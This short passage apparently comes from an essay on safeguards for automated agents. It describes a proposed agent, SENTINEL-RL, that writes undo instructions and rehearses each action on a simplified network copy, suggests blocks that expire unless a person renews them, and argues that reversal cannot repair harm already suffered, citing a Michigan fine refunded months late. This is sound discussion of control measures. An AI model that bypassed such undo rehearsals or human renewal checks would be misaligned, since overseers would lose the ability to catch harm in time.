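*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes an agent that, before each action, writes instructions for undoing it and tries it on a simplified copy of the network. A timer that lifts each block unless a person renews it would be a useful addition. Neither measure helps if the damage is done before anyone reverses the action. Michigan could refund a fine, for example, but the person fined had still gone months without the money.
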